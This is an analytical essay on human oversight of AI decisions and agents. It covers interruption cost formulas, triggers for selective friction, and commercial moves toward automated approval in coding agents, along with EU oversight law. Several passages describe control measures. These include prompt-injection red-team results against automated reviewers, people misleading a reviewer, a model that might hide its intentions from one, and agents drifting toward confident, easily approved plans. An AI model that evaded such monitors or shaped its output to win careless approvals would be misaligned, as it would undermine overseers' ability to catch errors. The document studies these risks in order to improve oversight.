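Hullman also argued against her own reaction, saying that interrupting people may work better than the alternatives and that researchers should say so even if the finding seems dull. She suggested using a plain interruption as a baseline to show how much of an improvement comes from paying attention at all. Without that baseline, a designer might credit an elaborate explanation for a gain that came mostly from making people pause. One commenter replied that interrupting oneself is harder than it sounds,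 and recalled driving 45 minutes to work without paying attention to anything. Another thought that stopping to think was probably necessary for better decisions but rarely sufficient.

Hullman's doubt leads naturally to the objection that forcing functions are paternalistic, though she does not call them that. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A designer who makes competent adults justify each decision assumes he knows better than they do how much thought it deserves. If users have already weighed the risk and decided that a quick look is enough, the friction overrides their judgement and wastes their time.

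The objection that friction is paternalistic has little force against most professional oversight. A hospital that makes a radiologist record her own reading before seeing the AI's does so to protect patients rather than the radiologist, and she accepted a duty to them when she took the job. She can still object that the step is useless or badly designed, but that objection rests on evidence about the step rather than on her freedom to take risks.

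The objection to friction is stronger when someone uses AI for her own purposes and would bear the consequences alone, as when planning a holiday or editing her own short story. Even then, she may want help with a habit she knows she has. If she tends to accept the AI's first suggestion, she could choose a setting that hides it until she has written her own, much as people put an alarm clock out of reach at night. If she can change the setting later, the friction supports her own decision. The designer still has to choose the default, and many users will never change it.

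## When an interruption is worth its cost

The designer or employer who sets the default has to decide how often to interrupt the overseer. By the earlier rule, an overseer has reason to check an answer when *qV* > *C*. The designer or employer must also consider that an interruption can make the overseer reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and that it takes her time even when she changes nothing.

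### The net value of friction

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. When it is wrong, friction raises the overseer's catch rate by *c*, and each missed error would have cost *L*. When the AI is right, friction raises by *r* the chance that she spoils its answer by replacing it with a wrong one, which costs *M*. The interruption also takes time worth *T* in every case. Its average net value per case is therefore

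$$p\,c\,L-(1-p)\,r\,M-T.$$

The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues provides rough values for *c* and *r*. On the questions that the AI got wrong, forcing added 19 percentage points to the share of people who found the main source of carbohydrate, so *c* is about 0.19. That gain alone would have raised the overall score by 4.75 points, but the score rose by only one. This implies that people did about 5 points worse on the three-quarters of questions that the AI got right, so *r* is about 0.05.

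If time costs nothing, friction breaks even when

$$\frac{L}{M}=\frac{(1-p)\,r}{p\,c}.$$

The middle column of this table gives the formula's results for AI systems with different error rates. The last column leaves out spoiled answers and shows how much a missed error must cost to justify a 30-second delay for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour.

| AI's error rate | Break-even *L*/*M*, ignoring time | Break-even *L* for a 30-second delay, ignoring spoiled answers |
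|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 | $11 |
| 10% | 2.4 | $26 |
| 5% | 5 | $53 |
| 1% | 26 | $263 |

At the error rate in the experiment, forcing was worthwhile even if a missed error did slightly less harm than a spoiled right answer. With an AI that errs in 1% of cases, a missed error would have to do 26 times as much harm as a spoiled right answer to justify forcing. Checking for fatal doses in a pharmacy might easily meet that threshold, since querying a correct dose usually wastes only a phone call, but checking the wording of internal memos would not.

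These inputs are rough estimates from one study, in which lay people made low-stakes choices about food. The value of *r* is especially uncertain because it depends on a one-point difference that could be due to chance. If forcing had left the overall score unchanged, *r* would be about 0.063, and the break-even ratio would be 1 at an error rate of 25% and 33 at an error rate of 1%.

The table also assumes that *c* stays the same as the AI improves. *c* may well fall, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If *c* halved, the ratio at a 1% error rate would double to 52. People who see few errors might also become less suspicious of right answers, which would lower *r* and offset some of that increase.

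#### The cost of time

The value of *T* depends on what else is waiting for the overseer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several AI agents that share one person's attention, so each answer she gives delays the other tasks that need her. If three other agents have stopped to wait for her, a question that takes her two minutes to answer adds six minutes to their combined waiting time.

The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a system uses her attention. In the model, the best policy is sometimes to ask more questions, because an agent can keep working after it asks and withdraw a question it later resolves itself. The paper recommends coordinating all the agents' questions centrally and penalising each one for the attention it uses. But the model assumes every answer is correct, so it covers *T* and leaves out careless approvals and spoiled answers.

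A designer can also set a limit on interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) evaluates how agents spend a fixed budget of the user's attention, and measures the burden of their questions as well as the number. Under such a budget, an interruption with a positive net value may still be a mistake if it leaves too little attention for a more valuable one.

### Interrupting only some cases

The formula gives an average, but the chance of an error and the harm it would do vary from case to case. Selective friction interrupts the overseer only when a trigger suggests that the net value is high. After the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues suggested using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it was likely to improve the decision substantially.

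*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this idea, which predates modern AI, to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who treated the choice of when software should act or prompt the user as a decision under uncertainty. In his work on notifications, the best time for an alert depended on how critical the message was, how much a delay would matter, what the user seemed to be attending to, and how disruptive the interruption would be.

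Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a trigger flags 500 answers, including half of the wrong ones. One flagged answer in ten is wrong, compared with one in 100 overall. The values of *c* and *r* are the same as in the meal experiment.

| | Interrupt every case | Interrupt only flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 10,000 | 500 |
| Extra errors caught | 19 | about 10 |
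| Right answers spoiled | 495 | about 23 |
| Break-even *L*/*M*, ignoring time | 26 | 2.4 |

The trigger keeps half of the benefit with a twentieth of the interruptions. However, the overseer gets no help with the 50 errors the trigger misses, and she may check those less carefully than before, as can happen with a warning light.

### What could trigger an interruption

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five considerations for deciding when an agent should stop and ask: whether the action is reversible, how widely it affects other systems and people, how confident the agent is that it has understood the user, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before. Confidence and novelty help estimate *p*, the chance of an error, while the others mostly help estimate *L*, the harm. A trigger based on the user's attention is meant to interrupt when *c*, the benefit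 of interrupting, would be large.

#### Uncertainty

A system that interrupts when the AI is uncertain needs a reliable estimate of the chance that each answer is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are a poor source of such estimates, because they often state fabricated content as fluently and confidently as facts and cannot reliably express the uncertainty that might prompt someone to check.

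Better estimates would not remove the problem of confident errors. Suppose an AI gives 9,000 answers with 95% confidence and 1,000 with 60% confidence, and that both figures are exactly right. The confident answers contain 450 errors and the doubtful ones 400. A system that interrupted only when confidence was below 80% would not flag more than half of the errors.

The trigger may also select cases where the overseer can do little. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. In the formula, those cases had a high *p* but a low *c*. The paper also cites evidence that cautious wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

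#### Disagreement between models

A second model can expose a confident error by giving a different answer, as the ratings behind the traffic-light cue were meant to do. This trigger works only when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions. They will disagree on 95% of the first model's errors if their errors are independent, but on only 50% if they share half of their errors.

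An overseer could not detect this weakness from the cases she sees. Because the models are equally accurate, the first is wrong in half of their disagreements in both situations. The interruptions would seem equally worthwhile to her, even though the number of errors that caused no interruption had risen tenfold.

#### Actions that cannot be undone

Interrupting before an irreversible action gives the user a chance to catch an error even when the AI is confident, because the trigger depends on what the action does and not on whether the AI has doubts. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends always asking for approval before an agent deletes files, sends emails or makes purchases, and generally not before it reads files or searches the web.

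Irreversibility is a crude guide to harm. Nobody can unsend a routine email, but most routine emails do no damage. The terms of a seemingly harmless web search, meanwhile, could reveal a client's secret. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) notes that coding agents usually decide when to interrupt based on the category of tool. A rule for all deletions treats deleting a temporary file the same as deleting a customer database. The paper proposes sorting each action in context into one of three groups: carry it out, ask the user, or refuse.

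*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this trigger, consulting an AI supervisor before every irreversible action by another agent. The supervisor then judges whether to intervene, and can replace only one action in the whole run. Under its instructions, letting a mistake through counts against it, and so does intervening in a run that would have succeeded. These correspond to the missed errors and spoiled answers in the formula.

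#### Signs of inattention

Software has trouble telling when people have stopped paying attention, which makes it hard to interrupt them at those moments. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded the eye movements, heart rates, typing and cursor movements of its 36 programmers. Neither eye movements nor the physiological signals reliably distinguished the silent defects that people resolved from those they missed. Asking people how confident they were would not have helped much, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed.

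Two simpler signs did differ between tasks where programmers resolved the defect and tasks where they missed it. When they resolved it, they spent longer on the task (an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8) and went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. A system that treated a pause in typing as a sign of inattention could therefore interrupt people just when they were checking most carefully.

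Time spent on the task is a more promising trigger for an interruption, but repairing a defect takes time, so the programmer may have spent some of the extra minutes after finding it. An experienced reviewer may also be quick because she is skilled. Comparing people with their own usual behaviour could reduce this problem. When the same person resolved one silent defect and missed another, they tended to rate their checking as more thorough on the one they resolved.

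The study also suggests that an interruption's effect may fade quickly. Programmers resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the order of the silent defect and the visible failure made no difference across the whole experiment. If the pattern is real, an interruption has to come just before the error it is meant to expose, so the system must be able to predict roughly where that error will be.

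#### Finding out what the triggers miss

All of these triggers can miss an error that is confident, plausible and apparently harmless. A designer can estimate the number of such errors by sending a random sample of unflagged answers for careful review. In the example with 10,000 answers, 50 of the 9,500 unflagged ones were wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about five errors. That is enough to show whether the triggers are missing a handful of errors or hundreds, but reviewing the sample would prevent few of them.

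### Tests of selective friction

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested an interruption triggered by whether the person or the model was more likely to be right. They asked 100 people multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Everyone could click a button to see a language model's answer. For 53 of them, the button led to a second one, but only on topics where they had outscored the model in an opening quiz. The second button compared the two scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the model's answer.

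People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly on any topic. This is a good sign if the aim is to encourage independent work. But the study measured clicks rather than errors caught, and it did not record what people thought before they saw the model's answer. The researchers had also lowered the accuracy of an already old model to about 30% on foreign policy and 60% on computer science.

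More worryingly, people in the friction group also clicked less on biology questions, although none of them had seen the second button on that topic. The model was right about 90% of the time on biology, while people in both groups scored 67%, so its help was most valuable there. Collins and colleagues suggest that warnings about the model's weakness on other topics may have lowered people's overall opinion of it or raised their confidence in themselves. A designer who applied the formula only to the interrupted cases would miss this harm.

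The trigger was also based on little evidence, since the quiz had only five questions per topic. Someone who knows half the material has about a 19% chance of getting at least four right, and could then be reminded of expertise they do not have.

#### Intervening when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, used a newer design to measure how well people resisted an AI's wrong answers. Participants answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and chose a final one. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In a preliminary study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

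The researchers then had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong, but only when trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance among doctors making diagnoses and lay people answering science questions. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI it left highly trusting people worse off than no intervention. A ten-second pause, which the researchers tested only on the science questions, also reduced overreliance when they used it only when trust was high.

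In Srinivasan and Thomason's final experiment, 60 lay people answered science questions with help from a real language model, the small and now outdated LLaMA-3.1-8B. When the model was wrong and people had initially disagreed with it, those with high trust switched to its answer 56.4% of the time without the intervention and 42.4% of the time with it. The adaptive system also gave supporting reasons when trust was below 5, and people then rejected fewer right answers (44.4% against 65.1%). In the formula's terms, the system raised *c* when trust was high and lowered *r* when trust was low.

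The main obstacle to using this design is that people had to report their trust after every question. The researchers also tried to infer trust from the interaction history, but none of their methods scored above 0.5 for detecting high or low trust, where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which a doctor or programmer seldom does. High trust, like heavy reliance, is often justified when the AI is accurate.

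#### Learning which kind of help to give

Software can also use past decisions to learn when to use each kind of support. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The AI could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request or no help.

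The researchers first recorded how 142 people did with a mixture of different kinds of help. They then used a learning algorithm to find which kind led to the most accurate decisions in each situation. The algorithm took into account the type of question, the person's knowledge and need for cognition, and a variable meant to represent the AI's uncertainty.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who received help chosen in this way were more accurate than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In the second experiment, they were also more accurate than people who always received an explanation alone and people whose help was chosen at random. Some groups were also more accurate than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition scored 75%, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people without help. In the second,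 people low in need for cognition scored 77% and the AI 73%.

These results show what selection could achieve with information that no real system has. The variable for the AI's uncertainty recorded whether its answer was right or wrong, a simplification that the paper calls unrealistic. The software mostly learned to withhold help when the AI was wrong. In practice, it would have to rely on the AI's confidence, so it would show people wrong answers that the AI was confident in.

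Even with perfect information, people did not make the best use of the AI. Those who scored 75% would have scored about 88% if they had accepted every right answer from the AI and done as well on the rest as they did without help. The gap is probably partly because the software did not always give a recommendation when the AI was right, but people must also have rejected or misused some good advice.

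The same kind of help can also work differently for different people. When advice was available on request, people low in need for cognition asked for it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it. Putting advice behind a button was therefore often much the same as giving the first group no advice.

### When the AI gives no answer

AI abstention means withholding the AI's answer in some cases, usually those where it is likely to be wrong. The user then decides alone, so abstention is worthwhile when she would do better on those cases without the AI. If the AI is right on 60% of them and she would be right on 70% unaided, withholding its answers raises accuracy by ten percentage points, but if she would be right on only 50%, it lowers accuracy by ten.

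Abstention may also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers compared how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

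| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves financially skilled | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two kinds of participant responded differently, although the fall among the less confident, taken alone, could be due to chance. Occasional abstention seems to have kept the self-described experts from tiring of the AI's advice more than it persuaded them to accept it. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, and rose slightly when it sometimes abstained.

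Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the burden of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Experts reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but that reduction accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points in the statistical analysis, leaving most of the effect unexplained.

The experiment does not show whether abstention helps people catch errors. The researchers chose the abstentions at random, and every recommendation the AI gave was sound, so accepting more of them could do no harm. With a real system, people might also accept more of its confident errors. Once they have learned that the AI stays silent when it has nothing useful to add, they may assume that any answer it does give is reliable. An experiment could test this by planting a few wrong recommendations among the last decisions and comparing how often each group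 accepted them.

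## Commercial pressure for seamless products and legal duties of oversight

The formula in the previous section counts every cost of an interruption, whoever bears it. A company that sells an AI product, or buys one for its staff, mainly has reason to count its own costs. Suppose the company bears the whole cost of the delay, *T*, but only a share *s* of the loss from a missed error. If friction spoils no right answers, it pays for the company only when

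$$p\,c\,s\,L > T.$$

If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a 30-second delay breaks even when a missed error costs $53. If customers or patients bear 90% of that cost, the company has no financial reason to impose the delay until a missed error costs about $530 in total.

This explanation of why a company might remove friction worth keeping is an inference from incentives. The evidence for other pressures is more direct. Users dislike approval prompts enough that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with them turned off. Vendors also advertise how seldom their agents stop. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often with an automatic reviewer than with manual approval. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*,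 a post on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Neither company gives competition as a reason for the change, though they probably pay attention to each other.

### Anthropic's change of default

Claude Code originally required users to approve every file change and shell command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automated check as a research preview. Anthropic called the existing default "purposefully conservative" but noted that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. It warned that the check might still allow some risky actions and recommended using it in isolated environments.

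Five months later, on 14 August, Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that the check would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

Anthropic gave safety as one reason, citing the experiment in which the check stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Another reason was that Claude could work on large tasks for hours without waiting for anyone. The company also reported that Team and Enterprise customers who used the check shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that colleagues usually review before accepting.

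The 25% figure does not show that the check caused the increase. Customers chose whether to use the check, and the most productive programmers may have been the first to use it. At a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools produced far more pull requests than their coworkers even before adopting the tools.

Two outside firms also tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check against some of these attacks, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen, but the check also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic never had access to.

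In the other comparison, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts worked against Anthropic's models with the check on, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Without these safeguards, 0.09% of attacks worked against Anthropic's models and 19.03% against OpenAI's. Anthropic's check had almost nothing to block, so the gap in results reflects the models more than the checks. Neither firm's test included people answering approval prompts, so neither shows whether the check is better than the overseer it replaces.

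#### Where customers kept manual approval

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Three of the four customer employees Vorwerck profiles take similar precautions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set the automated check not to approve messages to other people.

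Anthropic selected these customers, so we can't infer from them how common such habits are. All three used friction selectively, keeping it for actions that could affect other people or do serious damage. But each had to recognise those occasions and change a setting. Someone who never thinks about the setting will have the automated check for high-stakes work too.

### How OpenAI's defaults differ

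Codex relies more on a sandbox, a software barrier that limits which files an agent can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can normally edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. These requests go to the user unless she has chosen the automatic reviewer. OpenAI recommends starting in a read-only mode if the folder has no version control, which would let her recover earlier versions.

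| | Claude Code, original default | Claude Code, default since August 2026 | Codex, documented default |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Every file change and shell command | Actions in general, with exceptions the user has set | Mainly edits outside the project folder and network access |
| Who approves | The user | An AI model | The user |
| When the agent stops for the user | At every request | When it asks for help after a block, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When it needs to go beyond the sandbox |

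OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes automatic review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays in place. OpenAI is also making the swap easier. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a practitioner's account of an August release, describes a new option that lets users assign approvals to the automatic reviewer without changing their settings file.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the sandbox's contribution with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found safer alternatives for four of those seven, and only three actions led to a question for the user. The sandbox therefore eliminated about 93% of possible prompts without relying on human or AI judgement. Work inside the sandbox can still be unsafe, since an agent can write bad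 code or delete useful files in the project folder.

Anthropic treats users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many approve by reflex, while OpenAI presents its reviewer's 99% approval rate as evidence of usability. Neither rate measures how many dangerous requests are approved. On OpenAI's artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that overstepped the agent's task and 99.3% of actions in three categories of attack by malicious instructions.

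### An order to double output

When an agent works without approval prompts, a person may not check its work until the pull request is finished. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this later check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

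The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. One estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone at once and may or may not have involved AI.

Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

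This table applies the falling percentages to 100 pull requests before the increase and 310 after it, assuming that the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same period.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no other person reviewed grew ninefold, and the number that reviewers approved without a comment nearly tripled. Some silent approvals probably followed a careful reading, but the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which suggests that most of the extra work went into quick approvals.

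He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as people would have. But the share of undone changes reflects only faults that someone noticed, and neither measure captures code that works now but will be hard to maintain later. Planting known faults would have shown whether the new mixture of human and automated review caught more or fewer of them than before. The study also covers only one company and has no comparison with a similar company that set no target, so the order may not have caused the whole shift in review.

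Other evidence suggests the problem extends beyond this company. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said they had more pull requests than they could review properly, and those who used AI to help review did not report less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

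If Anthropic's customers produce 25% more pull requests, their colleagues have 25% more to review. Automating approval of an agent's individual actions is easier to justify if a person then examines the result closely. If an employer automates those approvals and also rewards output, people may pay little attention to either the actions or the result.

### Who should carry the burden of oversight

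Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers leave nearly all of this burden to users. Companies tell users to double-check an agent's work, but the tools for doing so are, in the paper's words, "virtually absent". A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step as an expert would, tracking the agent's plan and foreseeing side effects. The information she needs is scattered across long logs that grow faster than she can read.

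They also describe how poor oversight could make itself worse. A tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident. The developer records her approval as a success and uses it to improve the agent, which then produces more plans that are confident, simplified and easy to skim. The next user has even less reason to stop and think. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer rewards approval as a substitute for good work.

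Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and their evidence is indirect. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, but they do not trace an agent through several rounds of training on careless approvals. They suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident as its users tire. Developers could also compare approvals with an independent judgement of the work before training on them.

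One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper's reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise a series of actions as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it does not show that people will fail.

#### The case for replacing a check that people do not perform

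Trębacz and colleagues make similar observations about tired users and conclude that "approval friction harms security". Frustrated users turn off the sandbox, permit every Python command, or approve actions they do not understand. On this view, keeping the prompts gives the appearance of oversight but little actual oversight, and replacing them with a check that works improves safety even if the vendor also profits.

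The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that need no human judgement, limits on what an agent may do unasked, and review of related actions in a batch. An automated reviewer also takes over some of the burden that they say developers have left to users. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such a reviewer should supplement a person's judgement or replace it.

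The case for replacing human approval with the check is strong for obviously dangerous commands, since Anthropic's testers let through 86.4% of them and the check let through 11%. If longer unsupervised sessions lead agents to attempt more of these commands, the number attempted would have to rise nearly eightfold before the check let through more than the testers would have. If the human overseer had stopped 60% of them, a less than fourfold rise would be enough.

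The case is weaker when the danger depends on something only the user knows, such as the unstated limits in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that people have misled their reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer should not be relied on to catch a model deliberately hiding its intentions.

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out the option of fewer prompts in plainer language. It tested the check only against its existing prompts, which were frequent and often technical. The 13.6% figure is therefore a good argument against those prompts, but a weaker one against human approval in general. A vendor whose customers want fewer interruptions has little commercial reason to pay for the missing comparison.

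### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Law can counter commercial pressure by requiring companies to support oversight whether or not doing so is profitable. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

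The law explicitly mentions automation bias. A provider, the company that supplies the system, must enable overseers to keep in mind that they may come to trust its output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider's measures must be proportionate to the risk and suited to how people use the system.

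The article requires oversight by "natural persons", so an automated reviewer could help oversee a high-risk system but could not be the only overseer. It does not require anyone to approve every action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. One clause imposes definite friction by requiring at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

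*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The paper argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce. For example, a provider can display a warning about overreliance, but the hospital using the system decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

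Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, as Bahner and colleagues found with students who had only heard a warning. A provider might therefore satisfy the clause on automation bias with a measure that does little to help people catch more errors. The broader demand for effective oversight could support a stricter reading, but the article does not specify how to measure effectiveness.

#### When the duty applies

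Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it because the technical standards and national arrangements for applying it were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration;
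- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The same regulation also weakened a duty on training. Employers and providers previously had to ensure that staff working with AI knew enough about it, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

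A coding agent for ordinary business software would usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 would probably not have prevented Anthropic from changing its default, even if it had already applied.

### Whether oversight duties make bad systems acceptable

An older EU rule shows how a duty of human review can encourage token compliance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or consent allows a company to make such a decision, the person affected can demand human intervention. But a bank that has an employee confirm each loan refusal can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Regulators have said that human involvement must be meaningful, but this is difficult to verify from a record of clicks.

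*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests otherwise. The policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. They also let agencies and vendors avoid accountability, since the person who failed to catch an error is easy to blame.

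One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. The court required written warnings about the algorithm's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. The court therefore relied partly on judges to weigh the score correctly, without testing whether they could.

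The claim that people cannot oversee AI effectively is too strong as a general rule. In Yan's experiment, people who saw short, plain prompts blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, and physicians did better when Qazi and colleagues gave them cues about doubtful recommendations. Green acknowledges that cognitive forcing functions may help. His criticism is more convincing against policies that require a reviewer but not the conditions she needs to do the work. In comments to the Financial Times, summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he noted that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

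The claim that oversight duties legitimise bad systems is harder to test. In *Loomis*, the court relied on human discretion when it approved an algorithm, but the case does not show that the court would otherwise have banned it. Removing a review requirement might leave the same algorithm in use with no reviewer. Human review also has purposes besides catching errors. It can let a rejected applicant explain her circumstances to someone with the authority to change the result. A reviewer who listens and has time to act can provide this benefit even if they catch few errors unprompted.

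Green proposes instead that the institution bear the burden of proof. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

An agency could collect much of that evidence. It could use planted errors to estimate its reviewers' average catch rate, compare their decisions with and without the algorithm, and count how many of the algorithm's correct answers they rejected. It would still have to decide what catch rate was good enough, and neither Article 14 nor Article 22 specifies one.
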